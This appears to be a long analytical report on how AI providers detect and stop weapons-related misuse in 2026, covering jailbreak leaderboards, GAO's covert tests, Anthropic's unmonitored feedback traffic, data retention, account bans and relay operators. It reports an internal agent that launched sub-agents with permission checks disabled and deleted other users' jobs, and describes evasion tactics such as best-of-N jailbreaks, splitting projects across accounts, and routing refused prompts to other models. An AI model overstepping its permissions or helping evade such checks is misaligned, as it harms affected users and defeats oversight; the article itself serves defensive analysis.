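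### What the leaderboard leaves open in biology

FAR.AI's announcement says that an attack developed for $58 drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works reliably in just one subject. Even the expert's attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology, compared with ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5, which ranked last, may therefore be harder to misuse for biological weapons than Grok 4.3 while remaining weak elsewhere.

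The grading makes that uncertain. Timm and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail, then compared its decisions with human judgements of 600 answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology.

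If the grader missed a third of the biology successes, spread evenly across jailbreaks, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. Ten jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 reached 75%, so the misses can't have been spread that evenly. Still, a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber misuse, where the grader missed 11% of successes. The researchers argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, which is convincing for the overall ranking because the gaps are so large.

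Claude Fable 5's biology result may not hold for the narrower filter that Anthropic introduced on 7 August. FAR.AI reported results as of the week of 13 July, when Anthropic was still blocking nearly all biology questions. A filter that strict would stop many attacks without having to distinguish them from legitimate research. However, Opus 4.8 also resisted the attacks without such a blanket restriction, so the strict filter can't fully explain Anthropic's good results.

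The graders didn't check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic argued in 2025 that jailbreaks make answers worse, which would reduce the danger, but Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable. The leaderboard also measures only whether a model gives a harmful answer, so a provider's score doesn't improve if it flags the exchange afterward.

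### A proposed minimum standard

FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires providers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no one can reliably get practical help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks by using any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques. FAR.AI chose attacks that defences already in commercial use can stop. These defences include filters on questions and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes on its activations. A company that fails can't easily argue that the problem is scientifically unsolved, because its competitors have solved it.

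Passing the standard is less informative than failing it. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor and says it doesn't certify a model as secure. A provider could train its filters on the published types of attack and remain weak against others, although FAR.AI plans to revise the test as attacks change. A provider could also improve its score by blocking nearly all chemistry and biology questions. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A government that did so should also ask how often the safeguards block harmless work.

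### Cisco's 88%

Cisco, which makes network and security equipment, reported a much worse result for some of the same companies. Its researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, according to The Next Web.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with FAR.AI's finding that Claude and GPT models resisted its attacks. The 88% is the highest rate, not the average. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from general background to a laboratory protocol, while FAR.AI required detailed help on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. A person can also adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks could not do.

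Cisco's result is most useful as a warning about attacks that develop over several turns. Google's researchers had found a similar weakness in their tests on cyber misuse, where the preferred probe missed about a quarter of such attacks. The 88% figure doesn't measure how often someone would obtain a usable protocol.

### Four plans in under twelve hours each

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, went further and tried to produce complete attack plans. Its report (GAO-27-108814, published on 18 November) describes tests from the spring of 2026 in which investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the companies.

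They chose the four most-used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. One scenario was a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other was an attack on the power grid meant to cause economic damage. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the models, which were the consumer versions of the time, as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

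The platforms refused requests, removed information and suspended accounts, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO's investigators got around these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which platform had helped with which plan.

GAO also checked whether the plans would work, as far as it safely could. A bomb squad commander confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director interviewed in the article, said the grid plans had some flaws. Experts still thought the grid attack would have an effect, and GAO judged the plans "largely viable".

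Investigators assembled these plans from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The test doesn't quite support that, because an experienced investigator knows what to ask and may recognise a bad answer. GAO said the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

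Anthropic's more basic objection was that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it could not measure how much the chatbots had helped. Cybernews reported that they did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but GAO did not measure that difference. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing platforms. Four successes in four attempts are still some evidence that this team's chances were better than even, since with an even chance on each platform it would succeed on all four only about one time in 16.

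### How permitted answers add up

The investigators' conversations also show why scoring each exchange separately is not enough. GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the company classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals, and a third as redirections to something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards worked almost every time, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

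OpenAI reviewed its own part of the test and found three responses that fell short of its policies. It said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the prompts that produced them. That closes those three gaps, but someone assembling a plan can also use answers the policies allow. Monitoring the whole account is more likely to catch this. If the 300 prompts came from one account, about 100 refusals on related subjects would be a strong reason for a person to review that account.

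SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, offered a different explanation for Grok's result. It said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO's paid, US-based accounts had a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones. Payment details may help identify a user after an attack, but they are weak evidence of what the user intends, because an attacker can buy a subscription as easily as anyone else.

### Were these scenarios within the scope of CBRN monitoring?

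Conventional bombs are not CBRN weapons, and neither are drones or firearms used against the power grid. The grid plans did not clearly count as cyber misuse either, because the attacks were physical. Anthropic's 2025 rules for detecting chemical weapons left bomb-making to other safeguards, and its first blocking classifiers for Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons. OpenAI built its 2025 monitor for biology.

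GAO was therefore mainly testing the models' refusals and the companies' general moderation. Its results show how much a narrow classifier leaves to these weaker defences, but they are not evidence that a CBRN classifier missed a weapons request. Although a biological attack could kill far more people than a bomb, far more people can build a bomb than grow a dangerous pathogen.

FAR.AI tested explosives separately, and its attacks in that area failed against both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Better protection is therefore possible, at least against fixed attacks, but it may also block more legitimate work. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests partly disagreed about the ones on explosives and chemistry, because the same materials and procedures have industrial and educational uses.

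### A harmful answer, a jailbreak or a plan

| Evidence | Who made the requests | Subject | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Real users | Poisons and biological weapons | A harmful answer |
| FAR.AI | Automated tests, with some attacks chosen by an expert | CBRN weapons, explosives and cyberattacks | A jailbreak that worked on at least 75% of requests in a subject |
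| Cisco | Researchers | Biological weapons | Information obtained within five turns |
| GAO | Covert investigators | A bomb and an attack on the power grid | Information usable in a largely viable plan |

Whether a universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a single harmful answer depends on the task. A single answer may be enough for a simple poison, while a reliable jailbreak matters much more for a biological weapon. GAO's investigators produced their plans without having to show that any method worked on most forbidden questions. FAR.AI found methods that worked on most of them, but did not test whether anyone could use the answers to make a working weapon.

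### "You can find it elsewhere"

Some of this material is in books and on the internet. Pearl argues that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers said after earlier reports of this kind that the answers did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Scientists have also warned against treating an answer as a weapon. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the virologist Gustavo Palacios compares viruses to complex machines, and the article says that making a virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practical work.

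This is a good reason not to read "deadly accurate" as proof that ChatGPT gave its users a new ability. A textbook can be just as accurate. To find out what a chatbot adds, researchers have to compare its users with people who have only ordinary search tools. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT agent in 2025, and the average score on its abrin quiz was about six points higher with the agent than with search. Neither FAR.AI nor GAO made such a comparison.

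But a novice may be unable to find or use information that already exists. A chatbot can put scattered facts in order, explain them at the reader's level and answer follow-up questions. OpenAI employees reportedly thought a high-school student could follow some of ChatGPT's instructions, which isn't true of most technical papers. How much a chatbot helps depends on the request. For a well-known poison, it may save only a few hours of searching, though those hours could matter if someone is acting in anger. Answering a question about making measles resist a vaccine takes much more than looking up a recipe, but the person asking would still need a laboratory and considerable skill.

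*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who gets a refusal from one model will probably try several more. In July 2026, for example, if Claude Fable 5 refused to help an attacker with a chemical weapon, the attacker could turn to Grok 4.5, in which FAR.AI had found universal jailbreaks for that subject.

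## August 2026: traffic the monitors never saw

A dangerous answer can reach a user without any jailbreak if no classifier is checking the exchange. Anthropic disclosed a large failure of this kind on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026.

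In the human feedback stage of training, people talk to a model and judge its replies. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

The gap opened in the same month that Anthropic introduced its new protections with Claude Opus 4, and it lasted eleven months for the contractors. In its safety argument for that model, the company had expected such periods without working output classifiers to be rare.

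### One setting, two failures

The fault came from a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from logging their flags. Traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so nobody could find it later without searching the raw transcripts.

The missing log was arguably the worse failure. If a classifier only fails to block, reviewers still see its flags and can close the account. Here they had nothing to review and no sign of a fault, because a platform with logging off produces the same empty record as one where nobody asks about weapons. Anthropic would probably have found the fault quickly if it had sent a known harmful question through every route to the model and checked that each one produced a flag.

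Neither The Next Web nor the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, in its post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. Anthropic closed it in the same month that an outside tip exposed a different failure. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which for about two weeks gave them access to the powerful Mythos Preview model without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained that breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. Investigating the breach may have led staff to the larger problem, but that is a guess.

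Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000 people, and Anthropic found that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its category for known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The ideal job would have been red-teaming, because red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses and so have a legitimate reason to ask forbidden questions.

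### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterward. It told Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content and ran it over every message people had sent during the period. Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

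That is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where Anthropic itself thought an attacker could have hidden. If 35 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing all of them. A reader might also be unable to tell whether a red-teamer was keeping the answers for misuse.

The search probably had a high bar as well. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. In January 2026, Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary Claude traffic, a rate that would produce about 66,500 flags in 133 million exchanges. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because contractors' traffic is different and one transcript can contain many exchanges, but the search presumably passed over many transcripts that a blocking classifier would have stopped. Sonnet also searched what people wrote, and Anthropic's research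 had found that some requests can be recognised as harmful only once the model begins to answer.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects a beginner to need sustained help over weeks. But someone could spread a long project over many short conversations, and contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that an attacker might be stuck on just one or two steps, in which case a single exchange could help substantially.

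### Why Anthropic raised its estimate

Anthropic found no harm, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published that month while the gap was still open, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The reason is that, as Anthropic wrote, the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company failed to notice for eleven months that one safeguard was missing, so it has to be less confident that the others are working. The same report also raised the rating for harm from misaligned models, but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not the contractors.

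thezvi thinks this is the right worry and is struck by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. If someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, thezvi would now suspect that they had found a route where the classifiers weren't running. Bounties would not necessarily find such a route, because they send attackers to a model whose classifiers are on.

Outsiders have not checked Anthropic's account of the failures. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of it, can ask for an external review of the Risk Reports but has not. Anthropic says it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

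### Which traffic each company can check

The contractors' traffic went unmonitored by accident, but other traffic gets less monitoring because of a contract or a policy. The most important case is zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to keep a business customer's prompts and replies. Real-time classifiers can still check each exchange, but nothing is left for offline monitoring.

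Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models in June 2026. Its *Covered Models* lists six models, all of them versions of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for which Anthropic keeps prompts and replies for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

The rule also applies to customers who buy access to the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Otherwise a customer could avoid retention by buying from a different company. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, data from customers of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, stays in Amazon's systems rather than going to Anthropic, and data from customers of Google's equivalent stays in Google's.

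The Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models are not on the list, so customers with zero retention can keep using them. These models are weaker, but the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), from December 2025 to August 2026, involved them. The people responsible may not have had zero retention. A company will find few cases of misuse in conversations it hasn't stored, so a lack of known cases there would prove little.

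OpenAI, by contrast, keeps logs of API traffic by default, for up to 30 days, to detect abuse. Customers can apply to have their content left out, and those approved become responsible for making sure their own users follow the rules. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, then store and read the exchanges its classifiers flag. It must first notify the customer in writing. This works when the customer is a software company with one dangerous user, but the notice would warn a customer that was itself the suspect.

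| Traffic | Real-time checks | Stored exchanges for later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Yes, depending on the model | Yes |
| Fable 5 and its updates, business customers | Yes | 30 days by default, with temporary exceptions |
| Other Claude models under zero retention | Depends on the model | No |
| OpenAI's API, default settings | Yes, depending on the model | Up to 30 days |
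| OpenAI's API under zero retention | Yes, one interaction at a time | No, unless OpenAI or the customer turns on a special arrangement |
| A downloaded model on the user's own computer | No | No |

Older models are another gap. In November 2026 OpenAI's API still offered a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. OpenAI had promised in June 2025 to run biology monitors on products with its most advanced models, but it's unclear how it treats older ones. Lighter safeguards make sense for a model that can't help much with a weapon, as long as the company keeps checking that this is still true as people find better ways to use the model.

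Other companies have given less detail. Google's research on probes in Gemini, for example, does not describe coverage by type of customer.

### Exempt customers, testers and employees

Some people, such as researchers with trusted access, use models with fewer safeguards because their work requires it. For example, a provider can't test what a model can do if a classifier blocks every attempt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that outside evaluators and some early partners also work with reduced cyber safeguards.

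An exempt customer can also lose control of its own AI agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. Someone could in principle hijack an agent that has internet access and no biology classifiers, then use it for weapons work. Anthropic says this is extremely unlikely to provide meaningful help. As ai.rud.is recounts the argument, anyone who could reliably hijack such agents would already be doing it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and nobody is known to have managed this on a significant scale. The argument holds for a mass operation but is weaker for an attacker who needs only one agent for a few weeks.

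Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models for misbehaving AI agents, not for weapons requests. One monitor checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves software tools. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

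In another incident, an employee whose use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of other users' jobs. Anthropic discovered the agents because the jobs were missing. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents.

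### Models that anyone can run

Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, have public weights that people can download. No provider can monitor a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot fix jailbreaks in it or stop its use by closing an account. A company that hosts the model can run classifiers on its own service, but users can avoid them by running the model on a rented computer.

How much this weakens the monitoring of Claude or ChatGPT depends on how good open models are at the dangerous tasks. According to ai.rud.is, GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5, but this is an opinion from a cybersecurity perspective, and the two models could compare differently in biology.

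People can also use monitored models to build unmonitored ones. In a distillation attack, someone collects many of a model's answers, in breach of the provider's rules, and trains another model on them. The copy may gain some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in areas such as coding, cyberattacks or biology.

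Anthropic shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, to make the answers less useful for training other models. With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases some of what the agent writes between its actions. Anthropic tested these defences by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and cyber tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

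### How a project disappears into harmless questions

A classifier that runs on every exchange can still miss a project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, gave a cyber example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many people have good reasons to ask either question, but asking both is more suspicious.

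In an invented example, one user in a million is trying to build a weapon. That user asks ten questions over 60 days, and each is three times as likely to come from a weapon builder as from anyone else. If every question counts as independent evidence, the odds after *n* questions are

odds = (1 / 999,999) × 3ⁿ

| What one monitor sees | Questions | Chance that the user is building a weapon |
|---|---|---|
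| A single exchange | 1 | 3 in a million |
| One account, if the user has five | 2 | 9 in a million |
| One provider, if the user has two | 5 | About 240 in a million |
| The whole project | 10 | About 5.6% |

No provider should ban someone over a 5.6% chance, but it would be a good reason for a human reviewer to read the conversations. If the user spreads the same ten questions across five accounts, there is almost no reason to review them. Moving between providers has a similar effect, and so does using a relay platform that passes rejected prompts to another company's model.

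If the questions are evenly spaced, a provider that stores text for only 30 days also never has more than about five of them on file, which is half of the project, so 30 days may be too short for the slowest projects. The provider could keep a running score for each account after deleting the text, but it would then be recording suspicions about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

The calculation makes detection look easier than it is, because one virologist's questions resemble one another and so are not independent evidence. An analyst needs to find combinations that don't fit ordinary work, such as laboratory questions together with questions about avoiding the checks on orders.

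Some attacks can be detected from repeated requests but not from any single exchange. Anthropic describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. The successful version may not be flagged, but the hundreds of failed ones are easy to see in a stored history. Anthropic also says it has caught several attacks in which someone used a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it, and that it noticed them only by looking across many requests.

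### Looking across a user's history

People can't read months of conversations for millions of users, so the wider analysis also has to be automatic. In Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, a second stage filters out common false alarms. A tool then summarises the rest in layers so that the most worrying actions reach researchers, who read about 50 cases a week.

According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. The hypothetical second check in the discussion of rare events lost only 10% of its true flags, which was evidently too optimistic. A persistent offender will eventually be flagged if the true alarms are lost at random, but if the lost ones have something in common, the same kind of offender may get through every time.

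Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024, analyses overall usage rather than individual suspects. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of what people wrote. This can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to write a classifier for, or many accounts sending nearly the same requests. It is a poor way to find one careful person with an unusual project, because it protects privacy by showing only large groups.

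Each company can also analyze only its own traffic. Companies can share jailbreaks fairly easily under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, because a description of the method need not identify anyone. To connect five questions on ChatGPT with five on Claude, they would have to match users through something like payment details or IP addresses. That would mean giving competitors information about customers who are almost all innocent.

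### The privacy objection and the companies' answer

Banks, hospitals and law firms often promise clients that outsiders won't see their files. An AI provider's log holds another copy of those files, which a thief, a court or a careless employee could expose. Some customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so even a well-meaning reviewer at an AI company might not be allowed to read them.

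In the August Risk Report, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". The company thought it could lose business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. According to ai.rud.is, this reasoning is conventional, since security teams have long kept records of network activity because one event rarely reveals a campaign.

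Anthropic first responded to the privacy objection by limiting access to the stored conversations. By default, nobody at the company can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in cases such as an automated flag for potential harm, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. This reduces the risk from curious employees but doesn't help a customer whose rules forbid the data from leaving its premises.

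Five days after the Risk Report, OpenAI offered those customers an alternative. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff can't read the exchange. By November, OpenAI's API documentation listed the system as an option.

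Anthropic followed with a similar plan at the start of September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account. Automated checks scan a rolling window of traffic for stolen keys and for attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the new system is ready.

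*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the change as a retreat after pressure from businesses. The retreat was smaller than the headline suggests. In late November, Anthropic's rules still required 30 days of retention by default, and the temporary exception covered only the Fable models and only customers approved by Anthropic or its cloud partners. During the exception, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check the traffic, but the company gives up the ability to review it over a longer period, which it had called essential in August.

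The two permanent systems differ in who acts on a flag. OpenAI receives a limited signal and can use it to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer can then check its own records and choose to share the text in an appeal. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose staff handle them, and Anthropic's staff need not review anything. That suits a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key. It offers little protection if the organisation itself wants the weapon, or if the person who receives the flags also caused them. Anthropic can partly make up for this by choosing its customers carefully, though it has already seen dangerous research in credible institutions.

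OpenAI's approach also has a weakness, because a signal with only a category and a severity is weak evidence for cutting off a company. A vaccine maker, for example, could set off biology flags every day. If OpenAI can't read the exchanges, it has to trust either the classifier or the customer's explanation.

Neither system applies to ordinary consumer accounts. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic already stored consumer users' conversations before the June rule. Both companies built their biology safeguards to stop beginners working alone, who would probably use these accounts. Millions of people who ask a chatbot about their illnesses, marriages and debts probably use them too, and they have no legal department to negotiate for them.

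## February to November 2026: account bans and reports to the police

Besides blocking a dangerous exchange, a provider can close the user's account or report the user to the police. Both measures came under scrutiny in 2026. In February, an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In September, Anthropic described a relay operator who was using Claude again within days of a ban.

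### From a flag to a ban

When reviewers decide a user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI tries to revoke access immediately and stop the person from opening new accounts. Most cases end with the ban, and nobody outside the company hears about them.

OpenAI has started adding steps before a ban. On 30 October it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that several such conversations might get the account paused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In November it introduced 24-hour suspensions for people who seek sexual material involving children, Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

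| Misuse of OpenAI's models | First response | If it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious biology or chemistry requests through another company's product | A warning email to that company, or a delayed reply to the user | A block on the user or the whole company |
| Fixation on violence | ChatGPT ends the conversation | A temporary pause, or a ban if the user breaks the rules on violence |
| Sexual material involving children | A warning and a 24-hour pause | Longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police |

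A warning may be enough for someone who was curious or didn't know the rules. Someone working on a weapon would mainly learn from it that the provider has noticed. A provider may therefore prefer to investigate without warning the user, but the user could get more answers in the meantime.

OpenAI says it reviews appeals to confirm the outcome. Outsiders would need the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals to judge how often it bans the wrong people, but the October announcement gave no number of bans or pauses. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* publishes other counts. In the first half of 2026, the company received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests, and it sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material.

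### Blocking one user of another company's product

When people use OpenAI's models through another company's app, OpenAI may know only which company sent a request. If a company's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the company's access to GPT-5. One persistent user could therefore cause the app's other users to lose access too.

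OpenAI's solution is the safety identifier, a code that a company using OpenAI's API attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI recommends making the code by hashing the user's email address or internal ID. Hashing turns the same address or ID into the same string of characters every time without revealing the original, so OpenAI can recognise a returning user without knowing who they are.

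If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken the rules, it blocks the user's identifier, and all later requests with that identifier fail. It may currently do this for risky biological or chemical activity.

OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, which is a serious flaw because the system will sometimes block people by mistake. A biologist blocked in error would apparently need a new identifier, as would a guilty user trying to return. OpenAI relies on the company that manages the accounts to stop blocked users from opening new ones, but it can cut off the whole company after repeated violations.

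Identifiers are also optional, and they work only if the company in the middle is honest. A dishonest one could give the same person a new code every day or send everyone's requests under one code.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), provides the best public evidence on whether bans work. It describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic says the researchers got around its restrictions on where Claude is available and tried to hide the purpose of their work.

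| Research | What the classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later edited research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to the weakest models, according to Anthropic | Help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Did not block it | A full grant application in about an hour |
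| A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them | Mostly let it through | Help building both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through | Help with the research and with progress reports |

None of this proves that anyone wanted a weapon. Anthropic describes the people as working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Nearly all the work also had a plausible medical or defensive use. The venom project, for example, was meant to produce painkillers and other medicines, though its catalogue included molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis.

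Intent is especially hard to establish because a scientist may not know what a project is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The toxin researcher behaved more suspiciously, telling Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. But a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished work.

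Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, which is much easier to prove than an intention to make a weapon. Anthropic could therefore act without accusing anyone of that intention, but the regional rule would not apply to someone doing the same research in a supported country.

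The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design, because the users were experts designing new molecules that could become medicines, not beginners trying to make known weapons. Anthropic concludes that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

### The relay operator who came back

The chikungunya investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The classifier stopped every related exchange, but the company, Anthropic, investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude through servers in the United States.

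Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through partners that did not retain their data.

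The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Before release, the operator tested the change with questions Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator had presented the job as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

The operator kept using Claude after the ban, but the classifiers stopped the platform from relying on Claude for forbidden answers. The classifiers did more to protect Anthropic's model than to protect the public, because the researchers could still ask other models and Claude still helped edit their work.

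Someone who loses an account can easily get another from a proxy service. Anthropic's investigation of companies that copy its models found that these services create thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys.

The bird flu case is better evidence that the classifiers work. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, weaker models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that their help was mainly clerical. When the company retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 instead of a more capable model. This fits Anthropic's explanation that the classifiers made the stronger models useless for the project, although cost may also have influenced the choice.

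### What a ban achieves if the user returns

Suppose a banned user takes *r* days to get a new account, and the provider takes *t* days to detect and ban it. If this keeps happening, the user has access for a share of the time equal to

*t* / (*t* + *r*)

If a user needs three days to return after a ban and the provider takes 30 days to notice, the user has access about 91% of the time. If the provider notices after three days, access falls to 50%. Faster detection would therefore disrupt a project that needs regular help for months, but it would not stop a poisoner who needs only one answer.

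Even a temporary ban has other benefits. The user may lose saved conversations and have to pay a reseller. With each new account, the user may also make a mistake that links it to the old one. Anthropic also learned more about the chikungunya network by watching what it did after the ban, and could warn other companies.

But a ban does not remove the tools or knowledge a user already has. Anthropic also banned a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. By then, the group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. It had also test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong.

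Bans can also affect people who had nothing to do with the misuse. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. Closing it would have cut them all off, though Anthropic describes only one customer's application. In another case, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group developing military drones. The group had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

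### Users who don't know why they lost access

Providers look for evaders by checking for connections from unsupported countries, links to banned accounts and other suspicious activity. Many innocent people also share a device or payment card with someone else, or use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make them appear to be in another country.

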